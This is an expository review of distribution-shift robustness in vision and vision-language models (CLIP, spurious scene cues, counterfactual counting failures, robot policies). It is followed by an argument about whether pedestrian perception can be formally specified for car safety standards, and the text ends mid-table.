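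1. It scores 78.3 percent on the old test set.
2. The line predicts $1.11\times78.3-20.2=66.7$ percent on the new one.
3. It actually scores 67.0 percent, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points.

Models appear to have improved more when measured by accuracy drop than by effective robustness. AlexNet, an early deep network, lost 12.5 points between the two test sets, and the best model of 2018 lost 10.7. But the line predicts smaller drops for more accurate models. AlexNet's effective robustness is 1.5 points and the 2018 model's is 0.4, so six years of research produced much more accurate models that were no less sensitive to the shift once their higher accuracy is taken into account.

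More data of the same kind does not improve effective robustness either. According to Fang and colleagues, the groups led by Taori and Miller both found that training on a random subset of the data lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged, so the model stays on the same line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy under shift.

When accuracy after a shift rises linearly with i.i.d. accuracy, an engineer can use i.i.d. scores to choose between detectors, because the one with the best score will probably also be the best after the shift. This relation does not always hold. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s whose i.i.d. scores were almost identical but whose accuracy on pixelated images differed considerably. The relation is also not linear on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.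 In 2021, a new kind of model was much more accurate after a shift than the linear relation would predict.

### The jump with CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for text, and training makes the lists similar when the text belongs to the image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the most similar. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the task's labelled examples.

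Fang and colleagues report that CLIP lost about 6 points on the new ImageNet test set, half the usual drop. The best version scored 76.2 percent on the original test set, which implies about 70.2 percent on the new one. The linear trend for standard models predicts 64.4 percent, so CLIP's effective robustness, its accuracy above that prediction, is 5.8 points. Across seven test sets with different shifts, including sketches, artworks and household objects at odd angles, CLIP models closed up to 75 percent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy after the shift. Years of work on training algorithms had not produced comparable gains on these tests.

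Much of the advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues fitted CLIP to ImageNet by keeping its image features and training a new final classifier on ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4 percent, a gain they equate with about three years of progress. Average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. It rose on the re-collected ImageNet, the test set closest to the original, but fell by 4.7 points on artworks and 3.8 points on the household objects. Such a pattern would be expected if the extra accuracy came from cues specific to ImageNet, but Radford and colleagues left the explanation open.

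### Better concepts or broader data

Captions describe what a picture shows, so learning from them might give a model concepts closer to people's. Another possible explanation is that CLIP's 400 million training images from the web already included sketches, artworks and objects seen from odd angles, in which case the tests were outside ImageNet's distribution but within CLIP's.

Duplicates of the test images in the training data are not the reason. Radford and colleagues searched for them in 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2 percent, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The photographs of household objects could not have been in the training data, because they appeared later.

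Fang and colleagues then tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the sentences used in classification, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on these images with the text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Training with the captions added no robustness, and both models stayed close to the line for ImageNet-trained models.

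In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million web photographs without their captions, then refined it with class labels found by searching those captions for class names. The network used no language model, but it performed about as well as one trained with CLIP on the same photographs. The researchers conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more diverse training distribution. On this account, captions help indirectly, by letting developers use a huge variety of images without paying anyone to label them.

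One weakness of the first experiment is that its best caption-trained model reached only 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and captions might matter more for models that learn more. But later measurements agree with its result. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared many versions of CLIP and found that those trained on varied web data were robust, while those trained on captioned ImageNet images were not. The robust versions again lost part of their advantage when fine-tuned on ImageNet.

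If CLIP's robustness comes from diverse training data, that may be only because diverse data includes close matches for the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing every training image that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own training images are, then retraining CLIP on the rest. The new models lost little performance and remained far more robust than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy, so close matches can't be the whole explanation. The result is weaker evidence against the broader idea that CLIP's training data already covered the test conditions, because the remaining images may still include plenty of drawings and unusual viewpoints.

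CLIP does worse on images unlike those usually found on the web. It scored 88 percent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a simple linear classifier working directly on the pixels does better. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data, and concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". They call it naive to hope that a large enough dataset will cover everything. CLIP's performance could also be close to guessing on tasks that its training data probably did not include, such as judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph.

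*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP outperforms standard models mainly on natural shifts, which arise from how people take and collect photographs. On the benchmark's other tests, CLIP generally did no better.

The evidence therefore favours the training data over the captions as the source of CLIP's robustness. Broad data may make the test images more familiar, but it may also give CLIP better concepts than a standard network's, because a model trained on cows at the seaside as well as in pastures gains less from using the pasture as a cue. These two explanations predict different results only in conditions that the web doesn't cover, and CLIP's performance on MNIST suggests that much of its robustness ends there.

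### Larger models and misleading scenes

Developers have since released hundreds of models like CLIP, many larger or trained on more data. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 of them to find out which design choices are associated with robustness. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion weights, and their training sets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion examples.

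Each model was tested zero-shot on three datasets. ImageNet measured general accuracy. CelebA tested recognition of hair colour, with gender as the one misleading cue. UrbanCars tested whether a model could tell city cars, such as compacts, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Its images are composites of a car with two potentially misleading cues, the background and a second object. In the hardest images, a pickup stands on a city street beside a traffic light, or a compact stands in the countryside beside a cow.

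The table gives rank correlations across the models. A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models are more accurate on ImageNet, but model size is almost unrelated to accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars. The amount of training data remains a useful predictor, but ImageNet accuracy is a poor one, so "accuracy on the line" fails here, at least for worst-group accuracy. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83 and 85 percent scored 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 percent on the worst group, where guessing between the two possible answers would score 50 percent.

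Larger models often have more training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, going up a size raised accuracy by 2.6 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 4.2 points on the worst group of UrbanCars. But worst-group accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, sometimes by a lot, so it is safer to conclude that size has no reliable effect on it than that larger size lowers it.

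Extra weights apparently help a model use the surroundings, which is an advantage only when the surroundings are informative. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and second object both agreed with the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

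The selection of training data also affects accuracy. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about two billion examples averaged 78.7 percent accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, against 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the filtering. The models also differed in design, which may explain some of the gap, but comparisons between models of matching design also favor the filtered data.

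On a single, well-known misleading cue, the best broadly pretrained models can now match methods designed to handle such cues. One model trained on Google's web data reached 86.4 percent accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars and 89.2 percent on the worst group in CelebA, without any training on either task. Group DRO, one of the purpose-built methods, reached 86.7 percent on the worst group in CelebA with a much smaller network.

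### Predicting which model will fail

If ImageNet scores don't identify the robust models, engineers need another way to choose. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tested 40 openly available vision-language models on questions of the form "is there a [object]?", the kind a pedestrian detector has to answer. Across 18 of the models, the ranking by errors on randomly chosen objects was almost unrelated to the ranking by false reports of objects that the scene suggests (correlation −0.15).

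They measure how strongly a model relies on the scene by editing photographs. An image editor erases an object and leaves its usual companions, and the model then has to say whether the object is there. The control is a question about an absent object that has nothing to do with the scene. A model's reliance, $R$, is its error rate on the first kind of question minus its error rate on the second. If $d$ is the proportion of questions in the new setting for which the scene suggests the wrong answer, the predicted error there is

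$$\hat{\varepsilon}=\varepsilon_0+R\,d$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error on the original test questions. With several cues, each one adds its own term.

Suppose detector A has an original error of 5 percent and a reliance of 0.30, and detector B has 8 percent and 0.05. If 2 percent of images show misleading scenes, such as empty pedestrian crossings, the predicted errors are 5.6 percent for A and 8.1 percent for B. If half do, the predicted errors rise to 20 percent for A and 10.5 percent for B. B becomes the better choice when $d$, the share of misleading images, passes 12 percent.

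The prediction worked well on other kinds of misleading input. Mohammad and Younis measured models' reliance on text by pasting words onto images. This reliance predicted which models would be fooled by handwritten stickers on real objects, with a correlation of 0.93 among nine models they had not used to design the score. They also preregistered predictions for new images in which about 80 percent of the questions were misleading. On two collections, choosing a model by the formula instead of by its original error reduced error from 30.4 to 18.8 percent. On a third, it brought no improvement, contrary to their prediction.

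Estimating $d$ takes 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the new setting, far fewer than training a detector there would take. It also requires a list of cues to check, so the estimate would miss a shortcut that nobody suspected.

Developers can also try to remove a known association from a trained model. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) collects images that show an object without its usual surroundings, and others that show the surroundings without the object. It then trains the model further to preserve its correct answers on the first set and make it less likely to report the missing object on the second. This reduced errors caused by the background in several vision-language models, mostly without lowering their general performance.

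### Familiar things with one part changed

Changing an object while leaving the scene alone is a harder test for recent vision language models (VLMs) than pasting a familiar object onto the wrong background. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to count features in counterfactual images, including dogs with a fifth leg, an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and game boards with rows removed.

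Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the original images correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17 percent overall and 2 percent on questions about animals' legs. They usually said yes when asked whether a five-legged animal had four legs. About three quarters of all their answers about the altered images would have been correct for the originals.

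Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, and it could tell the animals with an extra leg from normal ones with 95 percent accuracy. The encoders had therefore captured the extra leg, but that information was lost or overridden before the models answered. Removing the background raised average accuracy on the altered images from 17 to 38 percent, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene prompts the models to give the usual answer.

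People under time pressure scored between about 45 and 96 percent on these questions, so some of them are hard for people too. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduced an easier set of 554 image pairs, mostly with small numbers of clearly visible parts. People scored 98.9 percent on the normal images and 97.5 percent on the altered ones, though these figures are based on majority votes of 25 people and so somewhat overstate individual accuracy. Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6 percent on the normal images and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. In more than three quarters of their errors on altered images, the models gave the normal count. Claude Sonnet 5, the most accurate model on normal images with 96.9 percent, fell to 47.5 percent on altered ones, below two openly available models that scored 62.1 and 64.6 percent.

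When the editing had removed a part, the models missed the change and gave the normal count about two thirds of the time, compared with roughly a quarter to a third when it had added one. Warning them that some images were altered raised average accuracy by only 4.3 points. Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and switching it on for four of the open models added 3.8 points on average. The two commercial models in the study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, were not their makers' strongest, so the results are a better guide to mid-range models of 2026 than to the best.

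Counting is an extreme case. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares original and altered images in five areas, and the loss varies a lot between them:

| Subject of the question | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, altered | Claude Sonnet 4, original | Claude Sonnet 4, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something is present | 97.1% | 57.7% | 88.8% | 62.3% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.1% | 19.5% |
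| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 77.7% | 67.3% |
| Medicine | 60.8% | 31.5% | 47.6% | 41.5% |

GPT-5 did better on the altered industrial images than on the originals, so altering an image does not by itself make a question about it harder. The first row is the most relevant to driving. There, a model was right 97 percent of the time on ordinary scenes but wrong about 40 percent of the time when the picture contradicted expectations. In most of those errors, the model gave the answer that would fit a normal scene of that kind.

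Newer models do much better on the test by Vo and colleagues. The best of their five models scored 20 percent in 2025. ByteDance's *Seed2.0* page, which presents the company's 2026 models, lists 80.6 percent for Seed2.0 Lite, 73.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.8 percent for GPT-5.4. ByteDance gives no details of the scoring, so the comparison with 2025 is approximate, but scoring alone can't explain a difference of 60 points. GPT-5.4 is about 31 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on this test, although the two are close on many of the page's other visual tests. Some developers seem to have largely fixed this weakness while others have not.

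### Robots that carry out the wrong task

When a model controls a machine, its classification errors affect how the machine acts. A vision-language-action model is a VLM extended to control a robot. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces movements. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether such models follow the instruction or the scene's appearance.

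In a simulated training set, one group of tasks was always shown from the left and another always from the right. The test swapped the views. The base model never completed the task in its instructions, and 73% of the time it carried out a task from the group it had always seen from that side. The model could still perform tasks, but the camera's position determined which one, a pattern that clumsiness from an unfamiliar angle would not produce.

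DILL, the proposed remedy, starts with two video encoders. One learns to give the same output for a clip when the viewpoint, lighting or background changes, and the other learns to capture those changes. The robot's model then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few moments and to keep information about appearance out of its representation of the present. With the views swapped, the robot completed 58 percent of the tasks using DILL, and the rate at which it did the wrong task fell to 0.05. A version trained on the same extra data to predict ordinary video features still never succeeded.

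The researchers also tested models on a second set of simulated tasks, with changes in appearance that were absent from their training on those tasks. The table gives success rates. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are existing models, and the third row shows the base model trained on DILL's extra data.

| | No change | Camera | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% |
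| UniVLA | 95.5% | 1.8% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Base model with extra data | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% |
| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% |

A new background barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, but the model almost always failed when the camera moved, so a single robustness score for it would be of little use. DILL's score fell by 11 to 13 points under every change. DILL also scored lower than OpenVLA-OFT without any change, probably because of the model it was built on, which scored no higher.

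On a physical robot, Kim and colleagues paired the target object's colour with a viewpoint during training, then swapped the pairs. The base model followed its instructions in 29.7 percent of trials and DILL in 80.2 percent. A simpler version, which used the encoder's output for the present instead of the future, reached 83.3 percent, so removing this shortcut did not require predicting future moments. Prediction may have helped with other changes. When the researchers added shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, which the encoders had not been trained to ignore, the base model succeeded in 64.0 percent of trials, the simpler version in 77.2 percent and DILL in 82.0 percent.

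DILL deals only with appearance, so it would not stop a robot from learning that the cup always starts on the left of the table. Kim and colleagues also warn against removing too much, because a background that is irrelevant to one task can be part of another.

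## The argument that perception cannot be specified in advance

Researchers can count a model's errors on five-legged dogs because a person can look at each picture and give the right answer. But proving that a detector is correct requires a written rule that determines the right answer for every image in advance. Engineers have argued for more than a decade that nobody can write such a rule for perceptual tasks, though some state this conclusion more strongly than their reasons support.

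### Stability control and scene interpretation

*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) gave an early version of the argument. It was written at Bosch, which makes car parts, and TÜV SÜD, a testing company. ISO 26262, an international safety standard for electronics and software in cars, assumes that engineers can fully specify a component before they build it.

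That assumption suits electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The system has to detect when the car is not turning as the driver intends. A textbook model gives the expected rate of turn, $r$, as

$$r=\frac{v\,\delta}{L\,(1+v^2/v_c^2)}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\delta$ the angle of the front wheels, $L$ the distance between the axles and $v_c$ a constant for the type of car. At 20 metres per second, with the wheels at 0.05 radians, a car with $L=2.7$ metres and $v_c=25$ metres per second should turn at about 13 degrees per second. If it turns much more slowly, the front tyres are sliding. Instruments can measure every quantity in the formula, so engineers can write down beforehand when the system should act. Spanfelner and colleagues consider the physical models behind such systems complete enough to yield a full technical specification.

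An automatic emergency brake has to interpret a scene. Its safety goal might be to prevent unintended braking, which engineers could define as braking when the system has not detected an obstacle. They would then have to define "obstacle", perhaps as an object on a certain path, and then define "object". A chain of definitions like this ends in speeds and angles for stability control, but for the emergency brake it ends in examples, which are sensor readings that somebody has already sorted into objects and other things.

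Physical models can be wrong too. Airbag designers commonly define an accident as acceleration above a threshold. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court, a pothole produced enough acceleration to set off an airbag, which led to an accident. The definition wrongly counted hitting the pothole as an accident, but it covered every possible acceleration, so engineers could study its errors before building anything. Spanfelner and colleagues call such a model oversimplified. They call a model that consists only of examples underspecified, because there is no general rule to study until training is finished.

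### The training set as a specification

A training set pairs inputs with correct outputs, and Spanfelner and colleagues accept it as a partial specification. But it covers only the images in it, whereas a specification covers every input that meets its precondition, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. A program that stored the training images with their labels and answered "no" to any other image would agree perfectly with the training set, but it would miss every person in a new image, so a car that relied on it would not brake for them.

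Even a close match to the examples is weak evidence that a model will be right on other inputs. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate this with a handful of points that lie close to a straight line but come from a sine curve. A line fitted to these points matches them well but is badly wrong elsewhere. Appealing to the whole training distribution does not help, because engineers know it only through the examples.

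### The five premises

The lack of a specification limits how engineers can check software. Salay and Czarnecki assessed the software-checking methods that ISO 26262 recommends, giving more weight to the more strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, engineers can use only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods, even if they understand how the program works. If they have a specification but nobody can interpret the network, they can use 97 percent of the testing methods and 26 percent of the verification methods.

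In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia and colleagues judge it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. The reasons in these papers amount to an argument with five premises:

1. A specification defines its terms independently of the network under test.
2. A detector's input consists of pixels, so those terms must ultimately apply to pixels.
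3. No known formula over pixels picks out the images that show pedestrians.
4. Defining "pedestrian" by legs, torso and head only moves the problem to those words.
5. If engineers had a full definition, they would not need learning.

The conclusion is that engineers have no complete specification for a learned pedestrian detector. The first premise rules out defining "pedestrian" as whatever the network labels as one, since the network would then always be right. The third premise is that no one has succeeded so far, and the fourth gives a reason to expect this to continue.

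The fifth premise explains why the gap is not an oversight. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) describe deep networks' ability to work without an explicit specification as a virtue, since it makes them suitable for problems that nobody can specify in detail. Salay and Czarnecki turn the premise into a rule that developers should not use machine learning if ordinary programming can meet a safety requirement acceptably.

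For a yes-or-no detector, the fifth premise is nearly true. If a machine can evaluate a complete postcondition $Q$, a program can test both $Q(x,\text{yes})$ and $Q(x,\text{no})$ and return whichever answer satisfies it. This program is a detector that needs no training. It might be too slow for a car, so engineers could still have a reason to train a network. Researchers have even trained networks to sort lists, although sorting has a complete specification. Engineers' use of learning is therefore weak evidence that no definition is available.

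### Two conditions for a pedestrian

An obvious way to test the third premise is to try to write a definition. Logicians distinguish two kinds of condition. A sufficient condition guarantees that something belongs to a class, and a necessary condition holds for everything in the class. For a correct detector $F$ and an image $x$,

$$C_{\text{suf}}(x)\Rightarrow F(x)=\text{yes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad F(x)=\text{yes}\Rightarrow C_{\text{nec}}(x)$$

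A condition that is both sufficient and necessary would be a complete definition. Salay and Czarnecki offer one example of each kind. Their sufficient condition is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up. Their necessary condition is an object less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. They say that each holds only with high likelihood, and a few cases show why:

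| What the camera sees | Pedestrian? | Limbs, torso, head, standing | Under 8 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing at the kerb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mannequin in a shop window | No | Yes | Yes |
| Life-size poster of a person | No | Yes, as far as the pixels show | Yes |
| Wheelchair user | Yes | No | Yes |
| Litter bin | No | No | Yes |
| Person in a 9-foot carnival costume | Yes | Perhaps not | No |

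The first condition excludes the wheelchair user but includes the mannequin and the poster. The second includes almost everything on a street but excludes the person in the costume. On each condition, the wheelchair user gets the same result as the litter bin, and the person at the kerb gets the same result as the mannequin and the poster, so no rule that uses only these two conditions can distinguish these people from these objects.

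Adding conditions would fix particular cases. Salay and Czarnecki suggest excluding figures in shop windows, since they may be mannequins, but that would also exclude a window cleaner standing inside. Adding "or sits in a wheelchair" would include the wheelchair user, but "wheelchair" would then need a definition.

Even the height limit is not simple. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) set it at 9 feet in an earlier paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. The difference matters for Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, who was 8 feet 11 inches tall. A single image is not enough to determine height, because an 8-foot figure 40 metres away covers as many rows of pixels as a 4-foot child 20 metres away. The condition therefore also requires a measured distance.

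### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki write their sufficient condition in formal logic. Its core is

$$\exists\,l,l',a,a',t,h:\;\text{Leg}(l)\wedge\text{Leg}(l')\wedge\text{Arm}(a)\wedge\text{Arm}(a')\wedge\text{Torso}(t)\wedge\text{Head}(h)\wedge\text{Connected}(l,l',t,a,a')$$

with two further clauses requiring the two legs to be different and the two arms to be different. (The formula leaves out the standing posture and does not attach the head, but a logician could easily repair both.) The notation is exact, yet a computer cannot apply it to an image without a test for whether a group of pixels is a leg. Legs can be bare, in trousers, under a long coat or half hidden by a parked car. Defining a leg by its thigh, knee and shin would raise the same difficulty three more times.

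The grounding problem is that the definition explains a word nobody can define in terms of pixels by using other words that nobody can define that way either. Cognitive scientists study a closely related question, the symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols become connected to the things they stand for. The specification of sorting avoids this difficulty because it ends in comparisons between numbers.

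One possible solution is to use a description that is closer to the image. Salay and Czarnecki propose deformable part models, which represent a body as a flexible arrangement of parts that a program can fit to pixels. An engineer can inspect the arrangement and see what it covers, which makes the definition easier to read. But the definition still depends on training data, because the program learns part of the model from examples.

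Another approach is to replace "pedestrian" with a term that sensors can measure. Salay and Czarnecki believe that engineers could precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", using radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Since pedestrians are obstacles, a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. However, the measurable term may include the wrong things. Spanfelner and colleagues describe how a system whose radar cannot measure height might mistake a drinks can or a drain cover for a car and brake for it. Engineers also test cars with soft dummies that produce the same sensor readings as real vehicles but do no damage in a collision. And if a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it needs to identify which of them is a person.

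### Family resemblance and labelling guidelines

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki suggest a deeper reason why perception is hard to specify. A car has to recognise human categories, and there is evidence that people cannot fully define such categories with rules and also need examples. The best-known philosophical source for this idea is Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common. Many involve winning and losing, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Patience has no competing players, and ring-a-ring-a-roses requires little of the skill of chess or tennis. Wittgenstein finds overlapping similarities rather than one feature shared by all games. He calls these similarities family resemblances, because relatives may share a build, a gait or an eye colour without any one trait being common to them all.

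An imagined critic replies that one could define "game" by listing all its varieties. Wittgenstein agrees that people can draw a rigid boundary around a word "for a special purpose", but says that they use "game" without one. Shawver's commentary, *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, gives the example of a speaker who might, for a particular discussion, let "game" mean an activity with a score and a definite winner.

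This supports the engineers' argument less than it seems to. Wittgenstein denies that ordinary use gives a concept a boundary, but he accepts that someone could draw one for a special purpose, and engineers have such a purpose. SMIRK's designers drew a boundary when they decided that their system need not detect people sitting or lying on the road.

Labelling guidelines define such boundaries in writing, so they are a better candidate for the specification than the training set. They could state that a wheelchair user counts as a pedestrian and a mannequin does not, which would decide several of the cases in the table. But they are written for people who can already recognise a wheelchair and a mannequin.

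*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes this dependence on the reader. A teacher explaining a word for something in the world must eventually point to instances of it, and the learner must work out what they have in common. Polanyi's examples include diagnosing a disease and recognising a face. British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but a witness who could pick someone out at an identity parade may fail to recognise even a real photograph of them. People rely on details they cannot list, which Polanyi expressed in a later book, *The Tacit Dimension*, as "we can know more than we can tell".

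Guidelines also omit cases that their writers did not foresee. In an example from Wittgenstein, someone asked to teach children a game teaches them to gamble with dice. The person who asked did not mean that sort of game, but need not have thought of dice when asking. Similarly, Abrecht and colleagues note that many data sets for pedestrian detection contain no electric scooter riders, because nobody foresaw them, and that detectors would generally classify these riders as pedestrians. A committee can add scooters to the guidelines once they exist, but a specification written in advance would have had to cover them already.

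Polanyi's evidence is also limited, because people may follow a discoverable rule without being able to state it. Most cyclists cannot explain how they keep their balance, but Polanyi accepts that somebody may find out.

### Prototypes and human judgement

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested Wittgenstein's idea experimentally. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of the members of six broad categories, such as furniture and vehicles, with 20 members each. Four categories had a single attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. Even the shared attributes were often useless for a definition. "You eat it" is true of all the fruits, for example, but also of many other things.

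People had rated the members that shared the most attributes with the rest as the most typical, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included a horse and an elevator, had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has a common element because they think of its typical members, such as cars and lorries for "vehicle", which do share many attributes. The list of vehicles also included a wheelchair, so a wheelchair user could reasonably count as a pedestrian or as the driver of a vehicle.

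The idea applies less well to narrower, everyday categories, such as cars and chairs. In the same study, Rosch and Mervis found that these categories have many more attributes common to all their members. "Person" is probably more like "chair" than like "furniture". If so, the lack of a common feature is not the main obstacle to defining a pedestrian.

The grounding problem remains even when a category has exact boundaries. Regulations can fix the shape, colour and lettering of a stop sign, but they do not give a formula for the pixels of every photograph of one, from any angle, in any light and under any amount of snow. The grounding problem therefore supports the engineers' conclusion better than family resemblance does.

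A specification based on prototypes, which answers "yes" if an image is similar enough to a typical pedestrian, needs a measure of similarity. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because moving the same figure slightly to the left changes many pixels. The features inside a trained network give a better measure, but then the specification depends on that network.

Human judgement could serve as the specification instead, with the right answer being whatever most competent viewers say when they look at the image. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues suggest that a formal specification may be impossible for tasks that involve a version of the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if people cannot tell its answers from a person's. Human responses define correctness for such tasks.

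People do not always agree, however. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed about clear cases, such as whether a chair is furniture. On doubtful ones, such as whether bookends are, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. A majority vote gives an answer for each item, but a different group, or the same group a month later, might vote differently. This matters little when labeling a pedestrian in plain view, but more when deciding whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian.

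Human judgement works well as a standard for testing, and almost every error rate for a perception system relies on it. But a proof has to cover images that nobody has looked at, so human judgement cannot supply the correct answer for all of them. Viewers also judge only the image, not the road itself, so they may all mistake a poster for the real object it shows.

### A specification from a more capable model

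A more capable model might replace the panel. If $g$ is a vision-language model far better than the detector, the postcondition could be $f(x)=g(x)$ for every image $x$. This postcondition is exact, it allows one answer per image, and a computer can evaluate it. It could be a very useful test for a small detector in a car.

It would show only that the detector agrees with $g$, not that either is right. A detector that matched GPT-5 perfectly would also make GPT-5's many errors on pictures that contradict expectations. Better models make fewer errors, but counting them requires labelled images, which again depend on human judgement.

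Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, use a learned model in a subtler way. Their perception network estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They proceed as follows:

1. They collect 10,000 simulated images of 16 by 16 pixels, each with the car's true distance and angle.
2. They train a second network, the generator, to draw the image for any distance and angle.
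3. They divide the range of distances and angles into 400 cells.
4. For each cell, a solver tries to prove that the estimate is within 0.25 metres of the true distance for every image that the generator can draw from it. If the proof fails, the solver usually returns a distance and angle at which the estimate is wrong.

Each successful proof covers infinitely many combinations of distance and angle, which no test could do. The engineers know the correct answer because they chose the distance before the generator drew the image. But the proof applies only to the generator's images. If the generator never draws worn paint or a wet road, the proof does not cover them. To show that the generator draws everything it should, engineers would need a specification of "realistic road image". Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that they define correctness relative to the generator.

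A future model might instead write an explicit definition of "shows a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels, but people would then have to decide whether the formula was right. Anyone can read the two clauses that specify sorting and see that they describe a sorted list. People couldn't check a formula with a million terms this way, so engineers would have to test it on labelled images, as they test a network. Salay and Czarnecki therefore require that a person can examine a specification and understand which cases it covers. A capable model could meet this requirement only by finding a definition that is short or well organised enough to understand, which the argument does not rule out.

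### Nonexistent, unknown or uncheckable

Writers differ in how strongly they claim that perception cannot be specified in advance. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki say that perception "may be inherently unspecifiable". Serrano and colleagues say it is apparent that a formal specification of correct pedestrian classification is impossible.

The strongest version of the argument, that no complete specification exists, is mathematically false if every image has a right answer. With 256 levels of brightness for each of the 360,960 pixels in a SMIRK image, the number of possible images is finite, though it has about 869,000 digits. A table listing the right answer for each image would be a complete specification. Nobody could write or store this table, but it exists in the same sense as a very large number that nobody has written down.

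Some images have no single right answer, because a person and a realistic poster of a person can produce the same pixels. No rule that receives only those pixels can be right about both scenes. Spanfelner and colleagues' claim that the weaknesses of driver assistance are "fundamental and not avoidable" is better supported here, because a better sensor can separate some of these scenes but not all of them. Engineers can still specify an answer for the ambiguous images, for instance by requiring the system to report a person whenever the image could show one. That rule would be complete, but it would cause some needless braking.

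A second claim is that no machine could check a system against a specification. Whether this is true depends on the specification's form. A computer cannot apply the English instruction "identify pedestrians", which Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki regard as complete but abstract. It can easily compare a detector's answer with another model's on one image, but proving that the two agree on every image is much harder. Serrano and colleagues name the difficulty of scaling up as the main obstacle to wider use of tools like theirs. That difficulty lies in computing the proofs, so it would affect a large network even if the specification were perfect.

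The argument best supports the third claim, that no suitable specification is known. The proposals so far each lack at least one of the properties that a verifier needs:

| Proposed specification | Answers for every image | Independent of any trained model | A machine can apply it |
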